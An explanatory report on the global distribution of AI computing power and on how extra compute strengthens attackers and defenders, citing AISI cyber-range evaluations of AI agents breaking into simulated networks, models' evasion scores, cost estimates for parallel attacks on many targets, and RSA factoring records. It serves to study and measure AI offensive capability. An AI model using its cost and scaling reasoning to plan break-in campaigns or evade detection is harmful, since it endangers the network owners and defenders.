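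Trade statistics also suggest this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Companies also use chips located in other countries. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has used 36,000 advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by NDTV. American export rules generally allow such rentals. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that China could draw on 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, including a million in foreign clouds. It expects 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million abroad (ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*). If that is right, nearly a third of China's computing power will then be in other countries, whose governments could cut it off.

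American companies also build data centres abroad, so they own more of the world's computing power than the 72% that has gone to the United States.

There may also be clusters that no outsider has found. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese totals in Epoch's cluster data as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. A secret military cluster would be missing from every figure here. A very large one would be hard to hide from satellites, but a hall of a few thousand chips looks much like any other data centre.

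### Why the machines are scarce

Every advanced AI chip passes through a chain of factories, and ASML is the hardest to replace. It makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it does not ship them to China. In *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, Heffernan points out that a less advanced Chinese machine announced in 2023 has never gone into service.

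Some of the chips a factory makes don't work. According to an estimate by the Center for a New American Security that Heffernan cites, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC gets about 90 working chips out of every 100 it makes with 7-nanometre technology, while the leading Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, gets about 26.

Outside China, fabrication has not been the tightest constraint on the supply of AI chips. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, together used only about 12% of the world's advanced chip production in 2025. The rest went into phones, PCs and other products, so the four companies could get more by outbidding the makers of those products. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, Epoch AI expects this room for expansion to shrink over the next few years.

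An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that can feed the processor quickly enough, and a packaging step that mounts processor and memory side by side. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the same four designers took over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and of CoWoS, the leading packaging method. They had hardly anyone left to outbid, so output could grow only as fast as suppliers built new factories. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of the four designers' spending on chip components between early 2024 and late 2025.

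High-bandwidth memory is also Huawei's main constraint. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It projects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory and its chips will do nine times as much computation per gigabyte, for a combined gap of about 100 to 1. Foreign memory could narrow the gap, but even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

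Finished chips need electricity to run, and Heffernan cites a forecast by the bank Morgan Stanley that American data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. SpaceXAI avoided waiting for a grid connection at Colossus 2 by installing gas turbines. It put them just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval there sooner.

China has the opposite problem, with plenty of power but too few chips. It added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. Heffernan concludes that energy will decide the contest, but also estimates that all the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use no more than about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026. Cheap power lets Huawei run inefficient chips but cannot make up for a shortage of them, so for now energy is mainly a constraint on the United States.

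Money is becoming a limit too. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and takes up most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the construction. Epoch calculates that once the top labs have absorbed the spare capacity, this spending would have to more than double each year for them to keep quadrupling their computing power annually.

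### What a large site costs

The cost of a 100,000-chip cluster depends on the chips. With H100-class chips, it would cost about $3.5 billion at the original Colossus's prices and draw 150 megawatts. The first phase of Colossus 2 had about 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, and Epoch estimates that it cost $9.1 billion, including the buildings and power equipment. At the same rate, 100,000 of those chips would cost $8.3 billion and draw 217 megawatts. The newer cluster does about two and a half times as much computation.

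| Site | H100-equivalents | Power for computing hardware | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, June 2026 | 276,000 | 340 MW | $12.9 billion |
| Colossus 2, first phase, October 2025 | 278,000 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
| Colossus 2, August 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| Huawei Horinger, November 2026 | 81,000 | 170 MW | $6.4 billion |

The cost in all four rows is about $38 million per megawatt, so Epoch seems to derive it largely from the power. Horinger's cost is probably the roughest estimate, since Huawei's costs may differ from American ones. The power figures are more informative. Colossus 2 gets about 1,180 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, and Horinger gets about 480.

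A site with one gigawatt of computing hardware would cost about $38 billion to build. Cooling and other losses raise its peak demand to between 1.2 and 1.4 gigawatts; the city of San Diego uses 0.8 gigawatts on average. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity for running the site at full capacity would cost a little over $1 billion a year. Five years of electricity would therefore cost about 15% as much as construction, so a builder can afford to pay much more for power that arrives early, as SpaceXAI did with its turbines.

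Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts, already more than one gigawatt. Colossus 2 has less power but more computing capacity. These figures are estimates too, and about 80% of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the two sites could easily be wrong.

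### Which shortage limits training, and which limits agents

The total supply of AI computing power is growing very fast. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI notes that growth was faster in 2023, at sixfold. Demand has grown at least as fast as supply, and the price of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

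The main shortage for training frontier models is of very large single sites, because owners still find it easiest to link chips on one campus. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its mid-2026 projections had seven sites, all in the United States, passing half a million H100-equivalents by the end of November. The largest site elsewhere, in Malaysia, was projected to reach 490,000.

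A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take less than three days on Colossus 2 and 36 days at Horinger, if each site ran nothing else and its chips achieved 40% of their peak speed. A run ten times as large would take about 26 days on Colossus 2 and almost a year at Horinger. Huawei could link several sites, but would have to move data between them fast enough to keep the chips busy.

Agents don't need to run at one giant site, because copies of a model can work in different cities or continents and exchange a few messages. Someone who wants to run very many of them is limited by the total number of chips available, wherever they are. When Epoch launched its database of data centres, the 13 large American sites in it held only about 15% of the world's AI computing power (Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). The other 85% was of little use for the largest training runs,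 but much of it could run agents.

Dealers often sell smuggled chips in lots of a few hundred, which makes it hard to assemble a training cluster from them. But if all 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were H100s, they could hold about 20,000 copies of Kimi K3, at 32 chips a copy.

The newest chips add more capacity for running agents than their share of total computing power suggests. They are faster at fetching weights from memory and exchanging data with neighbouring chips, the steps that limit the speed of text generation. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. A country with many old chips can therefore fall behind in running agents faster than its total in H100-equivalents indicates. Nvidia recently began shipping its next generation, Rubin, which will give its first customers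 a temporary advantage.

### What national programmes have bought

In 2025 only 33 countries had data centres that could train or run AI, according to an Oxford University analysis summarised in Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta*. American companies had designed more than 95% of the world's AI chips. Several governments have since tried to secure machines that they own, or that are at least on their territory.

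The United Arab Emirates has the largest plan. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, is building a campus that should eventually draw five gigawatts, and will operate it with American companies. Epoch expected the campus's first large section, Stargate UAE, to have about 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and two million by the beginning of 2028, which would be more than Colossus 2 has now. G42 owns the site, but OpenAI is its main user. In a crisis, the Emirates could close the buildings and Washington could stop the supply of chips, and neither could easily run the site against the other's wishes.

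Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain announced in 2025 that it would install several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000. Those first chips have about as much computing power as 45,000 H100s, or 4% of Colossus 2.

Europe's public machines are smaller. JUPITER, which opened in Jülich, Germany, in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation. That year, the European Commission announced plans for several "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. A one-gigawatt campus in France should hold close to 500,000 chips and serve the French developer Mistral. It relies partly on Emirati money and has a target date of 2028. *Stack battles*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, discusses whether specialising in fields such as AI for cars would make Europe independent or only less dependent.

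India has mostly relied on private companies for AI computing power. Its government pays operators to rent out chips at reduced prices, and about 38,000 were available by late 2025. The conglomerate Reliance planned a one-gigawatt data centre in Gujarat for 2027, using Nvidia chips.

Japan's national research institute AIST opened its ABCI 3.0 machine in January 2025 with 6,128 Nvidia H200s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s but more memory. The training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 15 months on this machine. But one copy of Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier, fits on 16 H200s, so the machine could hold about 380 copies.

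This is roughly the kind of independence that Woodward and Rogoyski consider realistic. They argue that smaller states can control where models run and what data they use, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace, because the cost grows 2 to 3.5-fold every year. Running models domestically would protect a country if a foreign company withdrew access to that company's models. But Japan would still depend on an American company for new chips and, if it chose Kimi K3, on a Chinese company for the model's next version.

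## How does more computing power make an attacker or defender stronger?

Someone with more AI chips can let a model work longer on one problem, or run more copies of the model. Researchers have measured the effect of this extra computing power most carefully in hacking, because they can build a simulated network, let an AI agent attack it and check whether the agent got in. Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

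### Two simulated networks

AISI calls its simulated networks cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines, and the agent starts on one of these machines without any passwords. According to Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (2026), a review of AISI's reports, the agent then has to explore the network, steal login details, move from machine to machine, tamper with the system that builds the company's software, and copy an internal database. AISI divides this attack into 32 steps. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates a power plant and has seven steps.

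AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, with budgets of 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. The budget covers both what the model reads and what it writes. An agent rereads much of its earlier work at each step, so it uses up tokens quickly.

Progress grew with the logarithm of the budget, which means that every tenfold increase added about the same number of steps:

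steps completed ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the range. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on The Last Ones with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million, so for this model b is about 6.

Newer models made a bigger difference than more tokens. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest of the seven models, averaged 1.7 steps. Eighteen months of model development added about eight steps at that budget, while a tenfold increase in tokens added six.

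The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for these steps and 14 hours for the whole attack, so the remaining ten steps were much harder. It later raised the 14-hour estimate to 20 hours. On Cooling Tower, even the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

Better models soon finished both ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6 would need about a billion tokens to average 22 steps, and nearly 50 billion to average all 32, if its straight line continued. Mythos Preview averaged 22 with 100 million, two months after the release of Opus 4.6. In May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version finished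 The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

The first study found no plateau up to 100 million tokens, but later work found some. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of five models were still improving on The Last Ones over the last doubling of the budget, from 50 million to 100 million tokens. Anthropic's older Sonnet 4.5 had stopped improving because it was stuck, and the newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off near the top. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. More tokens give a model time to try things, but they may not get it past a step beyond its ability.

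### Why the gain is logarithmic

AISI also has shorter tasks that each test a particular skill, such as breaking into a website or finding a flaw in a program. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Many models from before November 2025 gained little from larger budgets, because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes.

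AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests where the logarithm comes from. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, researchers compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any model had used to succeed. They found a power law:

tokens needed ≈ k × (human time)^α, with α between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore takes an agent about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. Suppose a test has equal numbers of tasks that take a person one to two hours, two to four hours, four to eight hours, and so on. Each doubling of the token budget then brings a similar number of new tasks within reach, so the success rate rises by about the same amount each time.

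AISI summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task (measured in human working time) that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. As of May 2026, the longest task in the set took 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation.

Raising the budget twentyfold thus made the horizon seven times as long. Under the power law, it would have grown at least twentyfold if tokens were the only obstacle. It probably grew less because the power law describes the success that used the fewest tokens, by any model, while the horizon requires a single model to succeed four times out of five. That is harder on long tasks, which offer more chances to make a fatal mistake. At the measured rate, an attacker with ten times the budget could reliably handle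 tasks about 4.5 times as long.

Newer models also make better use of a large token budget. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the horizon grew about 60% faster with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. An attacker with plenty of compute therefore gains more from a new model than one limited to short runs.

### What an attempt costs

A single attempt is cheap. On AISI's short tasks, runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. A 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. AISI estimated the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models, but neither finished The Last Ones.

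These prices are plausible given the hardware required. By the inference formula, a model the size of Kimi K3 needs about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations to process 100 million tokens. One H100 running at 40% of its peak would take about 14 hours, which would cost about $28 at $2 an hour.

*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) put the cost of one attempt by Mythos Preview at $12,500. Crosley explains that this figure prices every token as output, which costs five times as much as input. Crosley estimates the cost at a few hundred dollars.

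On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security settings and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The median run of GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that the fastest run cost about $50, and that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

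The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An attacker who had only that model would probably have gained more from access to its successor than from extra chips. The programmer who blogs as antirez argues more generally that better models, and earlier access to them, will decide the contest rather than "more GPU". One of antirez's examples is a bug in the operating system OpenBSD that combines a missing check with an arithmetic overflow. Weak models sometimes reported these problems without identifying how the two together created a security hole.

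The argument is persuasive for inference. But more chips could still strengthen an attacker or defender more slowly, because companies also need large machines to train better models.

### Many attempts at one target

Extra compute can also pay for separate attempts. If each has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

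Suppose that p is 10%, the rate at which Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones. Ten attempts then give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 attempts give

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90,

or about 90%. At $85 each, 22 attempts cost $1,870. If the chance were only 1%, the attacker would need 230 attempts and about $20,000 to reach the same 90%, which is still very little for a state. The Los Alamos researchers behind *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, who favour long-shot attempts for this reason, put the price of generating and testing a thousand new algorithms for factoring numbers at a few hundred dollars.

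However, attempts by copies of one model are often not independent. An average success rate of 10% could mean a 10% chance on every network, or certain success on one network in ten and certain failure on the rest. In the second case, 22 attempts on a randomly chosen network would together still have only a 10% chance of success. Repeated runs on a single range, like AISI's, cannot show which is closer to the truth.

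A failed attempt can also alert the defender. Suppose that the attacker makes one attempt at a time, each with a 10% chance of success, and that each failure has a 20% chance of leading the defender to shut the attacker out for good. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.36.

No amount of computing power raises this above 36% unless it also makes the attempts better or harder to notice. The attacker could launch them all at once, before the defender can react, but that would be much easier to notice.

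An attacker with a limited budget also has to choose between one long attempt and several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two using six models on five tests that didn't involve hacking. They either gave the whole budget to one attempt, or split it among ten and counted a success if any of the ten passed.

| Test | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total tokens at which ten attempts begin to win |
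|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 50% | 78% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 42% | 61% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |

Splitting the budget into short attempts worked best on questions that a model can answer in one go. On the other three tests, where a model works step by step with software tools, splitting a small budget left every attempt too short to make progress. Hacking is more like these three tests. Splitting the budget also helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did slightly better with one long attempt, although the comparison used only 12 problems.

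An attacker can look for the best length for each attempt by calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI and the security company Irregular found that on difficult tasks this cost falls as the budget per attempt rises, then climbs again. Very short attempts rarely succeed, and in very long ones the extra money is often spent on an agent that has already made a fatal mistake. Once an attempt has passed the budget at which the cost per success is lowest, starting a new one is better value than continuing.

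### Many targets at once

Extra compute helps an attacker much more when the goal is to break into many networks rather than one. Ten times as much compute adds a fixed amount of progress on a single hard task, such as the six steps that Opus 4.6 gained on The Last Ones. The same increase produces about ten times as many break-ins if the attacker spreads it over ten times as many targets of similar difficulty.

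At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost and speed, attacking 1,000 networks like Zero Energy would cost $168,000 and take 21 months if the attacks ran one after another. With enough chips to run them all at once, they would take less than a day at that speed, and the defenders of one network would have no time to learn from the attacks on the others. Giving each attack its own copy of a model as large as Kimi K3 would require 32,000 H100s, but the attacker would need fewer because one copy can serve several attacks.

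Extra chips cannot shorten a single attack in the same way, because each step depends on the result of the one before. A large machine therefore helps most in campaigns against many targets.

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan concludes that the number of tokens a hacking group can process over time, rather than the number of hackers it employs, will soon limit what it can do. In the experiments, agents built more than 40 working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) across six scenarios, and GPT-5.2 solved all six.

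That seems right for the work inside a network, but other parts of an operation may be harder to scale up. AISI's early ranges start with the attacker already inside. A real attacker must first get into each network, and a spy agency that breaks into 1,000 companies still has to find out which hold anything useful.

Defenders can also spread their compute over repeated searches for flaws in their own systems. Breunig argues that they must spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them. The formula for repeated attempts shows why this could take a lot of compute. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws and each search has an independent 10% chance of finding any given flaw. After 22 searches, about two flaws remain on average, and there is an 87% chance that at least one remains. Another 22 searches reduce that chance to 18%.

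Searching early gives the defender an advantage, because an attacker cannot use a flaw that the defender has already fixed, however many searches the attacker runs. But the calculation assumes that both sides have equally good models. An attacker with a stronger model may find flaws that the defender's model would never find, which is one reason Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to makers of critical software.

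AISI tried this kind of search on a copy of its own research platform. All the models it used found problems worth fixing. According to Crosley, one of them found a five-step attack route using less than £150 of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. But AISI needed its most experienced engineers to pick out the important reports from one part of the search. Ten times as many tokens would let a defender check ten times as many systems, but would also produce more reports for the same engineers to read.

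### Where extra compute helps little

Longer attempts help most when an agent can tell whether it is making progress. Hacking is well suited to them because it gives clear feedback, such as whether a stolen password works. AISI expects weaker gains where feedback is missing, late or unreliable.

McFadyen and colleagues tested the effect of feedback by letting models submit answers to Humanity's Last Exam repeatedly. The extra submissions raised the success rate by an average of 25 percentage points when models received feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they received none. On HealthBench, raising the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points.

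HealthBench was also the test on which ten short attempts had the largest advantage over one long one. That advantage exists only if someone can recognise the best of the ten answers, as the test's grader could. A patient given ten different pieces of medical advice would find it harder to tell which is best. A military planner has the same difficulty when a model generates ten ways to deceive an enemy and nobody can test them in advance.

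Physical processes also limit how much extra compute can speed up an attack. An attacker who wants to damage a power plant may have to wait for a pump to run, a tank to fill or an engineer to connect a laptop. If an operation takes ten days and nine of them are waiting, even an infinitely fast model would only shorten it to nine. More compute would, however, let the attacker prepare other operations during the wait.

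AISI's results on Cooling Tower provide little evidence about this limit because the plant is simulated. When the first version of Mythos Preview failed there, it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial controls.

### Networks with defenders

The cyber ranges The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders, and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. The ranges therefore measure whether a model can find a way through a vulnerable network, but not whether it could do so unnoticed.

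Zero Energy is more realistic, though still easier to attack than a well-guarded company. It had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to incidents. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off a Windows security feature that did not work properly in the simulation. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal services from the start.

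Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

Models seem to be improving more slowly at staying hidden than at breaking in. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its evasion score was 52%, compared with 51% for Sol. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark with 156 machines in eight simulated company networks, also found that agents under defensive pressure left warning signs and walked into honeypots, fake systems set up to expose intruders.

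Detection depends on the defender's alarm system. Crosley reports that when AISI's agents attacked a copy of its research platform, a basic commercial system flagged nothing, while a more advanced one flagged some of the activity as abnormal.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes experiments with AI agents as both attackers and defenders. Without defenders, the attacking agents succeeded 41 to 100% of the time. When Opus 4.6 defended a simulated military intelligence network, the attacker captured none of its 15 machines. In a simulated company, the defending agent tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of captured machines by 45%.

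A defending agent has to be ready at all hours because the attacker chooses when to strike. If the defender used tokens as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy, at about $11 an hour, guarding one network continuously would cost about $96,000 a year, the same as 570 attacks at the median price. The defender can reduce this by running a cheap monitor all the time and starting the expensive model only when the monitor flags something, but then safety depends on the monitor noticing the attack.

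## What does codebreaking show about rare machines?

Codebreaking is probably the oldest contest in which a few machines determined who could attack, and the computing it requires is unusually easy to calculate. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, and anyone who finds the key can read the message. In 1944 and 1945, Britain's Colossus computers were the only machines that could quickly find the settings of the cipher the German high command used to communicate with its armies.

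### The wartime Colossus and the DES cracker

The German cipher machine, made by Lorenz, had 12 wheels with about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ combinations of starting positions. No machine of the 1940s could have tried them all. The mathematician Bill Tutte found a way to test two of the wheels while ignoring the other ten. When the codebreakers guessed the starting positions of those two correctly, a pattern turned up in the message slightly more often than it would by chance. The two wheels had 41 and 31 positions, which left 41 × 31 = 1,271 combinations to test.

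Colossus, designed by the Post Office engineer Tommy Flowers, did the counting. It read a message from a loop of paper tape at 5,000 characters a second, so testing all 1,271 combinations on a 5,000-character message took about 21 minutes. A later version ran five tests at once and took just over four minutes. Flowers's team built the first machine in under a year, and ten were running by the end of the war. They helped about 550 people decipher 63 million characters of German messages. Even a thousand of these machines could not have done this without Tutte's shortcut.

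The second rare machine searched for keys by brute force, trying one after another. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher whose key is a string of 56 zeros and ones. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try all 2⁵⁶ keys (about 7.2 × 10¹⁶) in roughly a day. Few organisations apart from large intelligence agencies could have paid for one.

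In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 building a single machine to crack the DES cipher and show that it was no longer safe. The machine's roughly 1,800 custom chips together tested about 90 billion keys a second. It found the key to a public challenge in 56 hours, after searching a quarter of the possibilities. A full search would have taken nine days.

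### What one more bit costs each side

A brute-force search of a k-bit key takes at most

2ᵏ ÷ (keys tested per second),

so every added bit doubles the attacker's work. Suppose that one modern AI chip could test 100 billion keys a second, slightly more than the whole DES cracker. The last column of the table gives the time for 1.1 million such chips, about the size of Colossus 2.

| Key length | One chip | 1.1 million chips |
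|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 8 days | 0.7 seconds |
| 64 bits | 6 years | 3 minutes |
| 80 bits | 380,000 years | 4 months |
| 128 bits | 10²⁰ years | 10¹⁴ years |

A million is about 2²⁰, so a million chips can search keys 20 bits longer than one chip can in the same time. In a year, an attacker could search all 61-bit keys with one chip and all 81-bit keys with a million. The larger machine therefore gives its owner a special power only over keys of 62 to 81 bits, because anyone with one chip can break shorter keys within a year and even the larger machine can't search all the longer ones in that time.

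Defenders can move beyond that range with very little extra computation. After DES became too weak, banks encrypted their data three times with different keys, which tripled their own work and multiplied the attacker's by about 2⁵⁶. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which replaced DES in 2001, has keys of at least 128 bits. Moving from a 128-bit to a 256-bit key raises the number of rounds of scrambling from 10 to 14, so the defender does 40% more arithmetic while the attacker's search grows by a factor of 3 × 10³⁸.

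### The factoring records of 2026

AES works only if both sides already share a secret key. To agree on one over the internet, computers use public-key encryption, in which one key is public and a related one is private. The public key of the RSA system contains a number N, the product of two large primes, and anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. There are much faster ways to find them than trying every prime, so RSA keys have to be longer than AES keys to be equally strong. In *New RSA number factored*, Cook estimates that an 862-bit RSA key is only as strong as a 74-bit key in a cipher like AES.

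The best factoring method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, looks for two numbers x and y whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N. N then divides (x − y)(x + y), and the largest common divisor of N and x − y is often one of the primes. To find such a pair, the attacker first collects billions of relations between numbers that factor into small primes, which is called sieving. The attacker then solves a huge system of equations to find which relations to multiply together to get squares. Scattered machines can share the sieving, but solving the equations requires closely linked machines.

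A French and American team used this method in 2020 to factor RSA-250, an 829-bit challenge number. According to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), the work took 2,700 years of processor-core time on tens of thousands of machines.

Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that the work took 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $414,000, over roughly two weeks. Sieving took 78% of that time and solving the equations took about 10%. Lu moved the main steps of an existing program to GPUs, without using a new algorithm, and estimates that this made sieving about ten times cheaper than in the best publicly known work. Cognition's AI agents helped write and tune the code.

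On 19 September the Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis announced the factors of the 896-bit number *RSA-896*. The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026) adds that Claude adapted the same open-source program for GPUs and managed the job on up to 2,048 of them, using time that Anthropic's regular work didn't need.

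A standard formula for the work involved helps to separate better methods from machine time:

work ≈ exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

This makes RSA-260 about 2.6 times as hard as RSA-250, so the 2020 software would have needed some 7,000 core-years to factor it. Lu needed 13.4 GPU-years, so each GPU replaced about 500 processor cores. Newer hardware and better code both contributed to that gain, but it is hard to separate their effects. RSA-896 is about 2.6 times as hard again, so it would take 35 GPU-years at Lu's efficiency. Weis used 30, which is close to that, so if the GPUs were similar, the second record came almost entirely from more machine time.

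By the same formula, a 1,024-bit key is 30 times as hard to break as RSA-896. Breaking one would take about 900 GPU-years, or $28 million at Lu's prices, and 2,048 GPUs would finish in five or six months. Anyone with a large cluster could now break these old keys. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) puts the 2,048-bit keys in common use at 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times the difficulty of RSA-896, which means about 10¹² GPU-years, or roughly a million years on all of Colossus 2.

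### When a better method replaces the machine

The attack on HAWK shows how much more computing a new idea can save. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent a message or a software update, and was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers. Experts had reviewed it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several copies of Claude Mythos Preview, working together, found an unused symmetry in the mathematics behind HAWK. One copy dismissed the idea too early, another made it work, and the two agreed on the attack by exchanging messages. The researcher in charge was not a specialist in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

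The search took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage charges. It reduced the expected number of operations needed to break HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the finished attack runs in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on one 96-core server. At the same speed, the old attack would have taken that server 28,000 years.

At $2 a chip-hour, $100,000 would rent about 830 H100s for 60 hours, a cluster that many companies could afford. But they could not get the model, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. The scarce machine mattered earlier, when Anthropic trained the model.

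The larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to break. Doubling the key length would restore HAWK's strength but remove much of its appeal as a compact scheme.

Mythos Preview achieved much less against AES for about the same money. It sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES, with 7 rounds instead of 10, by a factor of 200 to 800, or 8 to 10 bits. The attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, so nobody can carry it out. Cryptographers have attacked AES for 25 years, so there are probably fewer easy ways left to improve those attacks than there are for a young scheme like HAWK. Two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that the AES result was right, which was longer than it took to discover.

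People still find shortcuts without AI. Researchers in San Diego and at the French institute Inria showed how to forge RSA signatures without factoring the key, if the attacker can first get a system to apply the private key to a great many chosen numbers. The work took 1,380 core-years for a 1,024-bit key, while factoring would need 500,000 to 1,000,000, according to Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026). The team wrote the code by hand and used no GPUs.

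Google DeepMind's agents, working with researchers from the same two institutions, then extended the threat to some signatures with padding, fixed data that systems add to prevent forgery. iXBT reports that the padding gives no protection if the attacker controls about half or more of the signed block.

### What a large quantum computer would change

Longer RSA keys would be a poor defence against a quantum computer. Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, turns factoring into the problem of finding how often a sequence repeats. For example, dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves the remainders 7, 4, 13 and 1, which repeat every four steps. Raising 7 to half of four gives 7² = 49. Of the numbers on either side, 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50 shares the factor 5.

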